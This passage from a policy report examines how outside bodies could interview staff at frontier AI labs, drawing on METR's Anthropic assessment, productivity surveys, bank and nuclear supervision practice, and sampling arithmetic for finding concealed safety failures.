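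METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence for this comes mostly from benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

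The interviews helped METR understand the reasons behind the numbers. One researcher said that coding up a single idea used to take a day or more, so staff left some experiments undone. With AI, they now tested far more of their ideas. This account describes how AI could speed up research, which a rising benchmark score can't show. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup, which gave METR an alternative explanation to consider. Staff also described early signs of AI working more autonomously in some parts of model training. Brinsa notes that METR had time with researchers who could explain what the internal figures meant, which may have been as useful as any single opinion.

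Staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. METR guessed about 80%, with substantial uncertainty, and thought other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, also said the exact contribution of AI was hard to pin down. When staff disagree about a cause, an interviewer can report the range of views but can't determine the answer by counting them.

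These interviews were about productivity, so employees had little to fear from answering frankly. The interviews don't show whether the same people would have admitted to bypassing a safety control.

### Feeling faster and being faster

During METR's assessment, Anthropic staff estimated their own speedup in informal emoji polls on Slack. Their average estimate was that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work in October 2026. Brinsa reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence.

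The figure can't be compared directly with METR's estimate of two, because AI can speed up a person's tasks much more than it speeds up the whole project. Suppose researchers spend half of a project writing code and half waiting for training runs. If AI makes the coding twelve times faster and leaves the waiting unchanged, the project takes 54% as long as before, so it is about 1.8 times faster. The Anthropic staff could have been right about their own tasks, though people also misjudge how much faster AI makes those.

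The clearest evidence that people can misjudge how AI affects their productivity comes from a trial METR ran between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. METR randomly assigned their tasks to be done with or without AI tools. The developers took about 20% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

That result describes the tools of early 2025 and shouldn't be taken as a measure of how much AI helps developers now. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe its problems in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. A growing number of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. They were probably among those who gained most from it, so the trial would tend to underestimate the speedup. METR had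 also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. METR judged the data unreliable and began redesigning the experiment.

The gap between perceived and actual speed in the first trial still matters for interviews because such comparisons are rare. In 2026, METR knew of no other study that had collected both survey answers and experimental results from the same people on the same measure.

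Sceptics had already raised the problem about Anthropic's surveys. For Claude Opus 4.5, fewer than 20 heavy users reported a median productivity gain of 2x and a mean above 3x. The researcher Hjalmar Wijk, quoted by the LessWrong user wunan, suspected that these numbers were inflated. For Mythos, the reported gain was 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be just as well off without any AI assistance if every technical employee could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Redwood Research thought that very unlikely.

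### What 349 technical workers reported

Some of the inflation in self-reported gains may come from asking about speed rather than value. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked separately how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable their work had become. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of days, but gain little of value because nobody would have bothered to build it without AI.

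The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed from using AI. METR asked about the gain in value in three ways: how long the same valuable output would have taken without AI, how many copies of the respondent working without AI the team would need to hire, and what fraction of the value would have remained without AI. The median gains ranged from 1.4-fold to twofold. Two of these questions produced different answers, although METR had intended their answers to be equivalent.

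METR found the responses broadly consistent and removed only 10 of the original 359 for poor quality. Consistent answers can still be wrong, since a person can hold the same mistaken belief throughout a questionnaire. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both were overstating. Two more made claims that seemed doubtful given what AI agents could do. Another appeared to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this increased speed or quantity more than value. It couldn't judge the remaining two.

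METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have corrected for the known tendency to overestimate gains, or overcorrected for it. The sample also has problems, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded and many of the other respondents came through its staff's professional networks.

The table compares the self-reports with whatever other evidence exists.

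| Who answered | Gain they reported from AI | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 16 open-source developers, early 2025 | About 20% faster | METR's trial showed them about 20% slower |
| Fewer than 20 Anthropic staff, on Claude Opus 4.5 | Median 2x, mean above 3x | No experiment on the same staff |
| Anthropic staff, on Claude Mythos | 4x | Redwood Research thought a literal 4x very unlikely |
| 349 technical workers, February to April 2026 | Median 3x in speed, 1.4x to 2x in value | METR's spot checks suggested that some of the highest claims were too high |
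| Anthropic staff in Slack polls, October 2026 | 12x on average | METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which is a different quantity |

METR still considers surveys worthwhile because they are cheap and easy to run inside AI companies and can cover matters that no experiment can. It advises companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to ask managers or productivity researchers, who may have a more grounded view than staff rating themselves.

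### Which questions staff could answer

Staff gave their most useful answers when they described their own work. The researcher who recalled skipping experiments could say what had changed and why, and an interviewer with access to experiment records could check the account. Nobody has published such a check, so the main reason to trust these answers is that they are specific. Only estimates of how much time AI saves have been tested against measurements of the same people, and those estimates were badly wrong.

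Repeated estimates may be better at showing change. If people always exaggerate by the same proportion, the error cancels out when an interviewer compares rounds. METR's respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, a rise of about half, which would be correct even if both figures were too high by the same factor. However, they gave the 2025 figure from memory a year later. Anthropic's figures of 2, 4 and 12 can't show a trend either, because they come from different groups and different polls. METR hopes to survey the same participants again, which would also let it compare their forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027 with what they report then.

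The question about replacing a junior researcher went wrong for another reason, which was that respondents had different thresholds in mind for what counted as replacement. An interviewer could have asked all 16 respondents, including those who gave reassuring answers, how they understood the question before asking for a probability.

On how a company trained or monitored a model, the record consists of one interview that matched the company's answers and one company answer that later needed correcting. The corrected answer was Anthropic's, about training pressure, even though Anthropic had far better access to its own training history than any outsider. An interviewer who asks about such facts should also ask whether the respondent has checked them or is relying on memory.

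## How bank and nuclear supervisors question staff

METR needed Anthropic's agreement to interview its staff, but American bank examiners can question bank staff without the bank's consent. Under 12 U.S.C. 481, an examiner may look into all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers and agents under oath. Congress first granted this power in 1864. The statute's paragraph on bank affiliates, which the Federal Reserve reproduces, also lists directors and employees among the people examiners may question. Examiners seldom use the oath in routine work, but officers who are reluctant to talk know that it is available.

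### From the request letter to the exit meeting

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. It must examine each one at least every 12 months, or every 18 months if the bank is well run and has less than $3 billion in assets. At the largest banks, teams of examiners work year-round and report their conclusions as they reach them.

At a small bank, the examiner in charge begins by sending a request letter, for which the OCC's *Community Bank Supervision* handbook provides a standard form. The letter asks for documents such as loan lists, board minutes, lending policies and internal audit reports. The team reads them, decides where the risks lie, and divides the work by subject, so one examiner may take lending while another takes information technology.

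Most interviews happen during this work. Suppose the lending examiner finds several commercial property loans that break the bank's own lending limits. The examiner asks the loan officer how the bank came to approve them. If the officer says that a credit committee approves every exception, the examiner can look for its decision in the loan file and the minutes, then ask the head of credit the same question. Examiners choose interviewees by role rather than at random, so they talk mostly to whoever runs a process or did the work in question. The bank generally knows who spoke to whom.

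At the exit meeting, the examiners give management their preliminary conclusions, and managers can correct factual errors. The board then receives a written report that rates the bank's capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

### The findings a bank must fix

The OCC calls the problems that a bank must fix "matters requiring attention". Its policy of 27 August, *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), restricts them to two kinds. One is a departure from generally accepted standards of prudent operation that has materially harmed the bank's finances, or could reasonably be expected to harm them or the federal deposit insurance fund. The other is a substantive violation of banking law.

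Each finding covers a single concern and has five parts, known as the Five Cs: the concern, its cause, the consequences of doing nothing, the corrective action, and management's commitment to take it. In the lending example, the concern might be large loans outside the bank's limits, and the cause might be a committee that had stopped meeting. The examiner may say what the bank must achieve but may not prescribe in detail how to do it. If management can't commit to a plan during the examination, it has 30 days from receiving the written finding to do so, and it must name the people responsible for carrying it out.

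Examiners then check progress, normally every quarter, until they have confirmed that the fix is in place and works. If the bank's internal auditors have a satisfactory rating and have checked the fix themselves, examiners must rely substantially on their work. Once the fix is confirmed, examiners must close the finding without waiting to see whether the fix lasts. If the bank misses its deadline, the OCC can escalate to an enforcement action.

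A weakness that falls short of the standard can become only a "supervisory observation". The bank doesn't have to act on it or show it to its board, and examiners may not track what the bank does. Much of what staff reveal in interviews would probably fall into this category. If ten employees said that nobody dares to question the head of trading, the bank could ignore this unless the examiner could connect their silence to a foreseeable financial loss or a broken law. The OCC adopted the policy alongside a joint rule with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. In Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*, Comptroller Jonathan Gould describes the changes as a return to supervision based on risk.

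### What the secrecy protects

Examination reports, ratings and examiners' correspondence are confidential supervisory information. They belong to the supervisor, and a bank that publishes its own rating without permission breaks the law. This confidentiality is meant to make banks more open, since their admissions can't start a run or end up in a newspaper. A federal statute also lets a bank give its supervisor legally privileged papers without losing the privilege against anyone else. No comparable rule protects an AI company that shares papers with a private evaluator. And while a bank needs its supervisor's permission to publish, Anthropic can redact METR's reports.

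Supervisory secrecy does little to protect individual employees, because it keeps information from the public but not from their managers. The OCC tells examiners to name the people responsible for a problem in the finding whenever possible. A loan officer who explains frankly why an approval is missing may therefore be named in the finding. An interview programme at a frontier lab that copied these secrecy rules would protect the company's reputation but leave its engineers exposed to their managers.

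### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023. Depositors had withdrawn more than $40 billion the day before and were expected to withdraw about $100 billion more that day. The Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, published a review of its own performance seven weeks later. The review blamed the bank's managers and board first, but it also sharply criticized the supervisors.

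Examiners had found many of the problems. The bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. In late 2021 they issued six findings about how it managed liquidity, meaning its ability to pay depositors who want their money back, but still rated its liquidity satisfactory. In 2020, 2021 and 2022 they noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest rate risk, but they issued no formal finding on the subject until November 2022. They were planning to lower the relevant rating when the bank collapsed.

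The reviewers interviewed the Federal Reserve's own supervisory staff to find out what caused the delays. Staff repeatedly described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before drawing a conclusion. They had learned of this change from internal discussions and from watching what happened to colleagues' work. No formal policy required it, so a reviewer who read only the written rules would have missed it.

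More interviews with bank staff might have told examiners more, but they already knew enough to act sooner. In a similar case, the OCC's 2026 policy could speed up repairs, because a bank may fix five serious findings faster than 31 of mixed importance. But it could also lead examiners to wait for proof again, because it bars findings based on harm that is possible but not reasonably foreseeable.

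### Whether supervision changes what banks do

Supervisors spend more time on troubled banks, so simply comparing banks that get more attention with those that get less would make supervision look harmful. Economists have therefore looked for cases where the amount of attention varied for reasons unrelated to a bank's troubles.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares matched banks that receive different amounts of attention from supervisors. Supervisors give extra attention to the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, and a bank of a given size may rank near the top in one district and well down the list in another. The paper found that banks with more attention had less risky loans and less volatile results, and suffered less in industry downturns, without growing more slowly or earning less.

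In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) studied state-chartered banks that federal and state supervisors examine in turn on a fixed schedule. They report that federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors, and that banks reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal supervision. The facts at each bank had changed little between visits, so the results depended a good deal on who was asking and how strict they were.

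Supervision of savings institutions in five southern states fell suddenly in 1983, when the federal body that oversaw them moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas and lost most of its supervisory staff. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) found that these institutions then took more risk than similar ones elsewhere.

Together, these studies are good evidence that supervision affects risk-taking, but none of them separates the effect of interviewing staff from the effects of document reviews, ratings or the threat of penalties.

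### Culture supervision in the Netherlands

The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), relies far more on what people say and how they behave. Its *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* explains that the 2008 crisis convinced it to look beyond facts and figures to the people who produce them. DNB hired behaviour specialists and met scepticism from outsiders and from its own staff, some of whom wondered whether this was DNB's job. According to VoxEU's *Supervising culture and behaviour at financial institutions*, DNB was the first supervisor in the world to target culture and behaviour as risks in their own right.

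Reviews follow a set order, which Scholten (2015) described in a presentation to an American audience. Supervisors hold an intake discussion and study the firm's documents. They collect survey answers and self-assessments, interview people, and sit in on a meeting. They then write a report, start a first intervention, and later carry out another to track whether anything has changed. A review may look at the board, the firm's attitude to risk, its capacity to change, or the behaviour behind several problems that seem unrelated.

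According to Scholten's *Methods for Supervising Behaviour and Culture*, supervisors ask how much room a board's chair gives others to express their views, and whether the board arranges for someone to argue the opposite case before a big decision. Every director might answer both questions favourably. A supervisor who then watches the chair cut off the one dissenter learns something the directors' answers did not reveal, and can ask the dissenter about it afterwards.

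Supervisors have found real problems this way. De Nederlandsche Bank's *Moving from reflex to reflection* describes bank boards split into subgroups, where members did not discuss their disagreements and grew more frustrated with each other. But this work concentrates on the top of the firm. The UK Financial Reporting Council's note *De Nederlandsche Bank* says that supervisors spend less time on how culture forms lower down. Interviewers at a frontier lab would need to start lower, with the people who run the tests.

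The central bank says in *Supervision of governance, behaviour and culture* that the approach lets it detect risky behaviour early. The evidence for that is thin. For *To catch a frisbee* (2018), Smeehuijzen, Conley and colleagues spoke to 25 people, including central bank staff, senior people at supervised firms and third parties. Their study, which they called exploratory, could not compare supervised firms with unsupervised ones. The response has been mostly favourable, but nobody has shown a tangible effect on banks' results. Steven Maijoor, the central bank's chair of supervision, says in Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision* that he is "a little bit careful" about focusing too much on culture.

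### Inspectors who work at the plant

Unlike most bank supervisors, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives its inspectors desks inside the plants they inspect. The US has 55 operating nuclear power plants with 94 reactors (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2026). Each plant has at least two resident inspectors, for a total of at least 110. NRC rules require the plant's owner to give inspectors office space and immediate access. Plant staff may not tell colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

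Resident inspectors at nuclear plants attend meetings, watch work, read the log of reported problems and talk to whoever is on shift. An operator can mention a worry in passing, and the resident can go and look at the equipment. One NRC commissioner, voting on changes to inspections in 2026, argued that residents understand a site's strengths and vulnerabilities better than anyone else at the agency.

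Resident inspectors can miss problems even though they are at the plant every day. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, leaking boric acid ate a cavity through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid over several years, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The plant had resident inspectors throughout that time, but the cavity was not discovered until workers found it in 2002. The following year, the NRC rewrote its inspection procedure to make inspectors look harder at long-standing, unresolved problems.

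### Asking plant staff whether they would speak up

The NRC wants every plant to have a "safety conscious work environment", in which employees feel free to raise safety concerns with their managers or the NRC without fear of retaliation. The NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026) tells inspectors how to check. It suggests 19 questions, which inspectors may reword.

The most direct one is "Do you feel free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation?" An employee who doesn't feel free may well answer yes, so other questions approach the subject from the side:

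- Is it worth the time to enter a problem in the plant's official system, and does anyone reply?
- Does a supervisor have to approve the entry, and does that affect what people put in?
- Has any employee or contractor hesitated to raise a concern, and what was it about?
- How does management react when a safety concern means missing a production goal?
- Would you trust the plant's confidential channel for concerns to keep your name secret?

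Several of these ask about colleagues or about routine, so a respondent can describe a problem without confessing to being afraid.

The procedure calls for interviewing a cross-section of departments, such as operations, maintenance, engineering and security. Most respondents should not be supervisors, and they should include both newer and mid-career staff. Contractors are eligible if they have worked at the site for at least six months. Inspectors can interview people individually or in groups of eight to ten or more, but everyone in a group must be at the same level so that nobody has to speak in front of their boss. The inspector leading a group must be trained in running group interviews.

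Inspectors compare the answers with the plant's own staff surveys, records from its confidential channel, the resident inspectors' impressions, and the number of allegations workers have sent to the NRC. Warning signs listed in the procedure include several people in one work group who hesitate to raise concerns with certain managers, and a jump in allegations to at least double the industry average.

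If the first interviews suggest trouble, NRC managers can order a closer look under the agency's *Safety Culture/Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Followup* (2021). Inspectors then choose people at random from each affected work group, trying to reach 10 to 20% of its members, and question them in groups of 8 to 12. They ask about overtime, neglected problems and any manager's remark that might have discouraged people from speaking up. They report the answers only in aggregate and must avoid revealing who first complained. Someone who wants the NRC to act on a particular concern speaks to the inspectors separately, and the NRC handles the concern as a formal allegation.

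At plants in serious difficulty, a full assessment also includes structured observation. The NRC assigns two specially trained assessors to watch selected work and asks for up to five years of earlier culture assessments. According to NRC training slides, the extra care is needed because an interviewer's behavior can bias what people report about their beliefs and attitudes more easily than what they report about events.

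### Fewer hours for interviews

These interviews are now less certain to happen. The NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2024) included them in a regular team inspection. The September 2026 version still lists confirming a good work environment as an aim, but it says only that inspectors "may" evaluate it.

| | January 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Team inspection | Every two years | Every three years |
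| Time for the team inspection | 212 to 288 hours | 64 to 81 hours |
| Interviews about raising concerns | Part of the team inspection | An optional choice among the annual samples |
| Annual samples of selected issues | 4 to 8 | 7 to 9 |
| Time for the annual samples | About 71 to 77 hours, give or take 10 | 90 to 110 hours |

The team inspection now averages between 21 and 27 hours a year over the cycle, down from about 125. The longer annual samples offset roughly a quarter of that reduction.

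The change is part of a wider reduction in routine inspection hours, which the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* puts at 38% in total. The backgrounder also says inspectors will work remotely where document reviews and staff interviews are enough. The NRC argues that plants have performed better since 2000 and that some inspections find very little. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the five resident-inspector procedures the NRC eliminated had identified few performance problems.

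That is a reasonable argument for dropping a check on equipment that never fails, but it is weaker for interviews about speaking up. A run of reassuring answers could mean that staff are content, that they are afraid, or that they speak freely because they know inspectors will ask. The NRC can't tell which from its record of findings. It will learn more if concerns rise at plants where the interviews stop, but having fewer interviews will make a rise harder to notice.

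### What carries over to a frontier lab

Interviewers at an AI company could use much of the NRC's method almost unchanged. They could talk mainly to staff without management duties, interview managers in separate sessions, and compare the answers with the company's internal surveys and complaints. They could adapt the question about production goals to ask how management reacts when a safety concern threatens a release date. The Dutch practice of observing a meeting would also suit a lab, especially if the meeting decides whether a model is ready to release.

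The legal powers behind these interviews are harder to copy at AI labs. Examiners and resident inspectors have access because a bank needs its charter and a plant needs its licence. These powers also affect candour. Nuclear workers know that the inspector will still be there next year and that federal law forbids their employer to punish them for talking, but engineers at a lab can't be sure of either.

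Bank and nuclear supervisors can also judge answers against established standards. When a loan officer describes an approval, the examiner can use decades of law and banking practice to judge whether it was prudent. An interviewer who learns that a lab tested a new model's safeguards for four days has no accepted figure for how long the testing should have taken. The nearest standard is often the company's own safety framework, which the company can rewrite. Early interviews would therefore be better at showing that staff depart from the company's promises than at showing that the promises are good enough.

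The NRC (2026) lists formal qualification programmes for resident inspectors and safety culture assessors, along with a chapter on staying objective. Supervisors in both industries rotate people between sites to limit regulatory capture. METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic used little more staff time per week than the two resident inspectors at a single nuclear plant provide, and it lasted less than three months. A regulator could train more people, but it would compete for them with the companies it inspects.

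The biggest mismatch between these supervisors' methods and AI labs may be speed. In September 2023, Felts (2023) recommended to NRC colleagues that the follow-up procedure be widened from speaking up to all of safety culture, so that inspectors could step in earlier, but the 2021 version was still in force in July 2026. A three-year delay is tolerable for a reactor built in the 1980s, but a lab may release several models in that time. Even the OCC's faster timetable, which allows 30 days to promise a fix and requires a check every quarter, could end with examiners confirming a repair to a model that the company no longer uses.

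## Whom to interview and how often

When NRC inspectors follow up signs of trouble at a nuclear plant, they try to question 10 to 20% of each affected work group. Whether a similar share would be enough at a frontier lab depends on how many people know about a problem and how likely they are to mention it. The arithmetic vets use to decide how many animals in a herd to test for a disease also works for deciding how many staff to interview.

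### The chance of finding a problem

Suppose interviewers pick n people at random from a staff of N. Among the staff are k knowers, and a knower who meets an interviewer reveals the problem with probability p, the disclosure probability. The interviewers pick any particular knower with probability n/N, so the chance that this person reveals the problem is pn/N. If knowers decide independently, the chance that all k of them fail to reveal it is (1 − pn/N)^k. The chance that at least one reveals it is therefore:

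1 − (1 − pn/N)^k

*Important formulae for surveillance* (Sergeant, 2012) gives the same formula for detecting infected animals with imperfect tests. The formula is approximate because each knower the interviewers pick leaves one fewer interview place for the others, but in the examples below the exact answer differs by less than a percentage point. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses a similar approximation to decide how many items of nuclear material to check. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the exact method changes that number by at most three items.

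Suppose a company has 1,500 staff, 15 of whom know that it cut a safety test short. Interviewers see 60 randomly chosen people per round, and p, the chance that an interviewed person who knows about the problem reveals it, is 0.3. Each of the 15 then has a 0.3 × 60/1,500, or 0.012, chance of being interviewed and revealing it. The chance that none of them does is 0.988^15, or about 0.834, so interviewers have about a 17% chance of finding the problem in one round. Over four rounds, each with a fresh random draw, they have about a 52% chance.

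The odds are poor mainly because the interviewers meet so few of the people who know about the problem. In a single round, there is a 54% chance that they pick none of the 15. If they can identify the 150 people in the relevant teams, who include 12 of the 15, and draw all 60 respondents from that group, each of the 12 has a 12% chance of being interviewed and revealing the problem. The chance of finding it in one round then rises to about 78%, even though the other three are excluded.

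The result also depends heavily on p, which nobody has measured at an AI company. If p is 0.05 instead of 0.3, the chance of detecting the problem falls from 17% to 3% for the company-wide draw and from 78% to 22% for the relevant teams. Even if interviewers spoke to all 1,500 staff once, they would still miss the problem almost half the time. Interviewers who suspect that p is low should try to make interviewees more candid before adding interviews.

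A silent round is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If interviewers initially put the chance of a problem at 50%, a silent round in the relevant teams should raise their confidence that there is none to 82% when p is 0.3, but only to 56% when p is 0.05. The formula also assumes no false alarms, but respondents sometimes pass on false rumours.

### When knowers keep quiet together

Colleagues don't decide independently what to tell an interviewer. The 12 people who know may share a manager, hold the same kind of equity and have heard the same warning from the company's lawyers. They may also have discussed with each other what to say.

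In the extreme case, the 12 people who know about the problem are either all willing to talk or all unwilling, with a 30% chance that they are willing. The interviewers will almost certainly meet at least one of them, but the chance of finding the problem is now only 30%, because if one stays silent, the others will too. Interviewing everyone in the relevant teams doesn't help, and neither does another round, unless the group has changed its mind since.

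| Respondents in one round | Separate decisions, p = 0.3 | Separate decisions, p = 0.05 | Shared decision, 30% chance of talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of all 1,500 staff | 17% | 3% | 14% |
| 60 of the 150 in relevant teams | 78% | 22% | 30% |
| All 150 in relevant teams | 99% | 46% | 30% |

Real teams probably fall somewhere between these cases. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) describes a standard correction for surveys of animals that live in groups. This correction, the design effect, is 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number sampled from each group and ρ measures how alike the members of a group are. Suppose interviewers talk to ten people from each of six teams to estimate how many staff feel pressed by deadlines. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, and the 60 interviews give an estimate about as precise as 21 independent ones would.

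Interviewers can reduce the problem by covering more teams and interviewing fewer people in each. It also helps to find people who know about the same issue but report to different managers. A security engineer or someone in procurement, for example, may know about an issue without feeling bound by the research team's silence.

### Working out who would know

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* has a table showing which employees would know about three kinds of treaty violation. If a company made false declarations about a model, the people who knew would include researchers and engineers who worked on it, officials who ordered or coordinated the deception, and anyone who tampered with the technical checks. If the company secretly used a known computing cluster, the cluster's managers might know too. Many more people would know about a hidden data centre, including builders, guards,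 maintenance workers, chip and energy suppliers, and finance, procurement and legal staff.

An interviewing body could draw up a similar list for ordinary safety failures and estimate how many people in each role would know. For the shortened safety test, the 12 knowers in the relevant teams might be six people who ran the test, three who asked for more time and three who approved the release. The other three knowers might be a lawyer, a product manager and someone in communications. These numbers are guesses, but to make them the interviewers have to say who they think would have noticed.

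Published lists of contributors give a rough upper limit on how many people might know about a problem that affects a whole model. Baker and his co-authors counted 287 names for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. Companies define "contributor" differently, and the lists probably leave out data centre workers and product staff. A company that is deliberately hiding a problem can also limit how many people know about it. If only three of the 150 know, the chance of finding the problem in one round drops from 78% to 32%.

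The interviewers can then treat the roles on the list as strata and draw from each separately. Interviewing only the teams that seem relevant would be risky, because the list may be wrong. Moving ten of the 60 places to the rest of the company lowers the chance of finding the problem from 78% to 72%, but that seems reasonable in exchange for hearing from people the interviewers hadn't thought of.

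All of this requires an accurate staff list, or sampling frame, which the company usually supplies. Baker's group suggests checking the list against publications and social media, asking whether people have the knowledge their role requires, and comparing the headcount with what is normal for such work. In its guidance on auditing working conditions at suppliers' sites, Sedex (2017) tells auditors to choose their first interviewees while touring the site, because a list may omit workers the employer hasn't documented. At a lab, interviewers could check code records and on-call rotas for names missing from the list.

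### Random draws, volunteers and nominees

Prison inspectors have thought carefully about whom to interview, because detainees who talk to them may face reprisals. In *The risk of sanctions following visits by monitoring bodies*, Brasholt, van den Bergh and colleagues report that prisoners in Albania and Honduras described threats, humiliation and violence after inspectors' visits. Engineers at an AI company face far milder risks, but they too are safer when their employer can't tell why an interviewer chose them.

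The Association for the Prevention of Torture's *The Selection of Persons to Interview* (2009) recommends combining several methods, with a random or otherwise representative sample at the core. A random draw gives all interviewees the same innocent explanation for attending. How well it hides a source depends on which staff the interviewers draw from. In the company-wide example, if someone who knows about the problem reports it, there is a better than even chance that none of the other 60 respondents knew, so a manager who learns what was reported may need only the list of names to identify the source. A draw from the relevant teams includes about five people who know, on average, so it gives sources better cover and is also more likely to find the problem.

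Interviewing everyone in a key team best protects the identity of anyone who discloses something. If 12 people know a fact, all 12 attend interviews, so attendance doesn't help the lab identify who disclosed it. For small police stations, the Association for the Prevention of Torture advises inspectors to interview all the detainees or none, although it warns that the authorities sometimes punish the whole group. A lab's evaluation team may be small enough for the same rule to apply.

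Interviewers can undo this protection by keeping one person twice as long as the rest, so Baker's group suggests visits of equal length for all employees. The Association for the Prevention of Torture tells prison inspectors who want to see a particular person to interview others for a similar time before and afterwards.

Random selection normally means telling the company whom to release from work, which gives managers a chance to coach them. Sedex tells auditors to choose people as late as possible, ideally just before the interview. This is harder at a lab where respondents have meetings all day. *When technology is not enough* (2025), a study of cybersecurity culture at an industrial firm, invited a random sample through Microsoft Teams, where the researchers could see who was free. Interviewers at a lab could reserve an hour in everyone's calendar and announce the names on the morning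 of the interviews.

Volunteers, such as those who answered METR's open call at Anthropic, may reveal more than the same number of randomly chosen staff if people with worries are the most likely to come forward. But interviewers can't use volunteers to estimate how common a worry is, and if loyal staff volunteer instead, the results will be falsely reassuring. The Association for the Prevention of Torture advises inspectors to leave time for volunteers without relying on them. Because volunteering also makes a person stand out, interviewers at a lab could see volunteers during the same round as randomly chosen staff, so that colleagues can't tell who volunteered.

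Company nominees can be useful guides to how a system works. The Association thinks inspectors should generally agree to see them, as long as this doesn't displace their planned interviews. Nominees shouldn't count towards n in the formula, because the company might choose only people who know nothing or won't talk.

### Returning to the same people

An interviewing body that returns every quarter can interview the same respondents each time (a fixed panel) or replace some of them each round (a rotating panel). A fixed panel is better at showing change. If an engineer thought a safeguard would last a year and now expects it to last three months, the interviewer knows that the engineer's opinion has changed and can ask why.

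A fixed panel is much worse at finding hidden problems than a new group each time. If anyone who keeps quiet once will always keep quiet, interviewing the same 60 of the 1,500 staff four times still gives a 17% chance of finding the problem, compared with 52% for four different groups of 60. Replacing a third of the panel each quarter gives about 31%.

But people may open up as they get to know the interviewer. *Evaluating Complex Interventions Using Qualitative Longitudinal Research*, which draws on work with a school programme to prevent partner violence, reports that repeat interviews can build trust and make people more willing to discuss sensitive matters. If knowers who have stayed silent have a new 30% chance of talking in each interview, the chance that someone on the fixed panel talks within four rounds rises to 37%. It can never exceed 46%, the chance that the panel includes a knower.

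The repetition itself can also change people's answers, an effect survey researchers call panel conditioning. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024*, a survey of Austrian voters with up to 23 rounds, notes that respondents can get used to the format, which helps, but may also grow careless or drift towards extreme opinions. Lab staff might learn which answers lead to an hour of follow-up questions and avoid giving them.

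*Limited benefit of repeating a sensitive question* reports that when people were asked twice on the same day how many sexual partners they had had, about one in seven changed their answer, usually to a higher number. The new answers predicted herpes infection no better than the old ones, so they were not clearly more accurate. An interviewer shouldn't assume that a respondent's second answer is the honest one.

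Rotation lets interviewers check for conditioning by comparing newcomers with people who have already been interviewed several times. The Austrian researchers had no fresh samples, so they relied on differences in how many rounds people had completed. In the 150-person group, 240 interviews a year would average 1.6 per person, so the programme would get both newcomers and returners without much planning.

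### Incidents, leavers and contractors

After an incident, interviewers should see everyone involved separately and within days, rather than wait for the next regular round, because memories fade and the team settles on a shared account. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on events that could trigger a review, such as a failed safeguard, a jump in capabilities or a change to the permissions of AI agents. Outsiders usually can't see these events, so they depend on the company to report them. Regular rounds give interviewers a chance to learn about any that the company didn't report.

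Former employees may speak more freely than current staff. The Association for the Prevention of Torture says this of people released from detention, and it seems plausible for former employees, who no longer have a manager to fear. Suppose that 15 of the 150 people in the relevant teams leave in a year, that they are as likely as their colleagues to be knowers, and that leaving doubles p from 0.3 to 0.6. Interviewing all 15 would then give a 52% chance of finding the problem, compared with 31% for interviewing 15 current staff. The doubling is an assumption, and former employees may still hold equity or have signed agreements that discourage them from talking.

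Companies often hold their own exit interviews, but then the employer controls the answers. An outside body could offer an interview to every departing employee on the relevant teams, so that accepting one wouldn't look like a complaint. It should make the offer within weeks of their departure, because knowledge of a lab's practices quickly goes out of date.

Contractors are easy to overlook because they may not appear on the staff list. Sedex sets an interview quota for workers the site doesn't employ directly. Auditors interview all of them if there are three or fewer, four if there are 8 to 48, and ten if there are 100, up to a maximum of 25. A lab could apply a similar scale to outside testers, security guards and cloud engineers.

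### Quarterly rounds or a continuous presence

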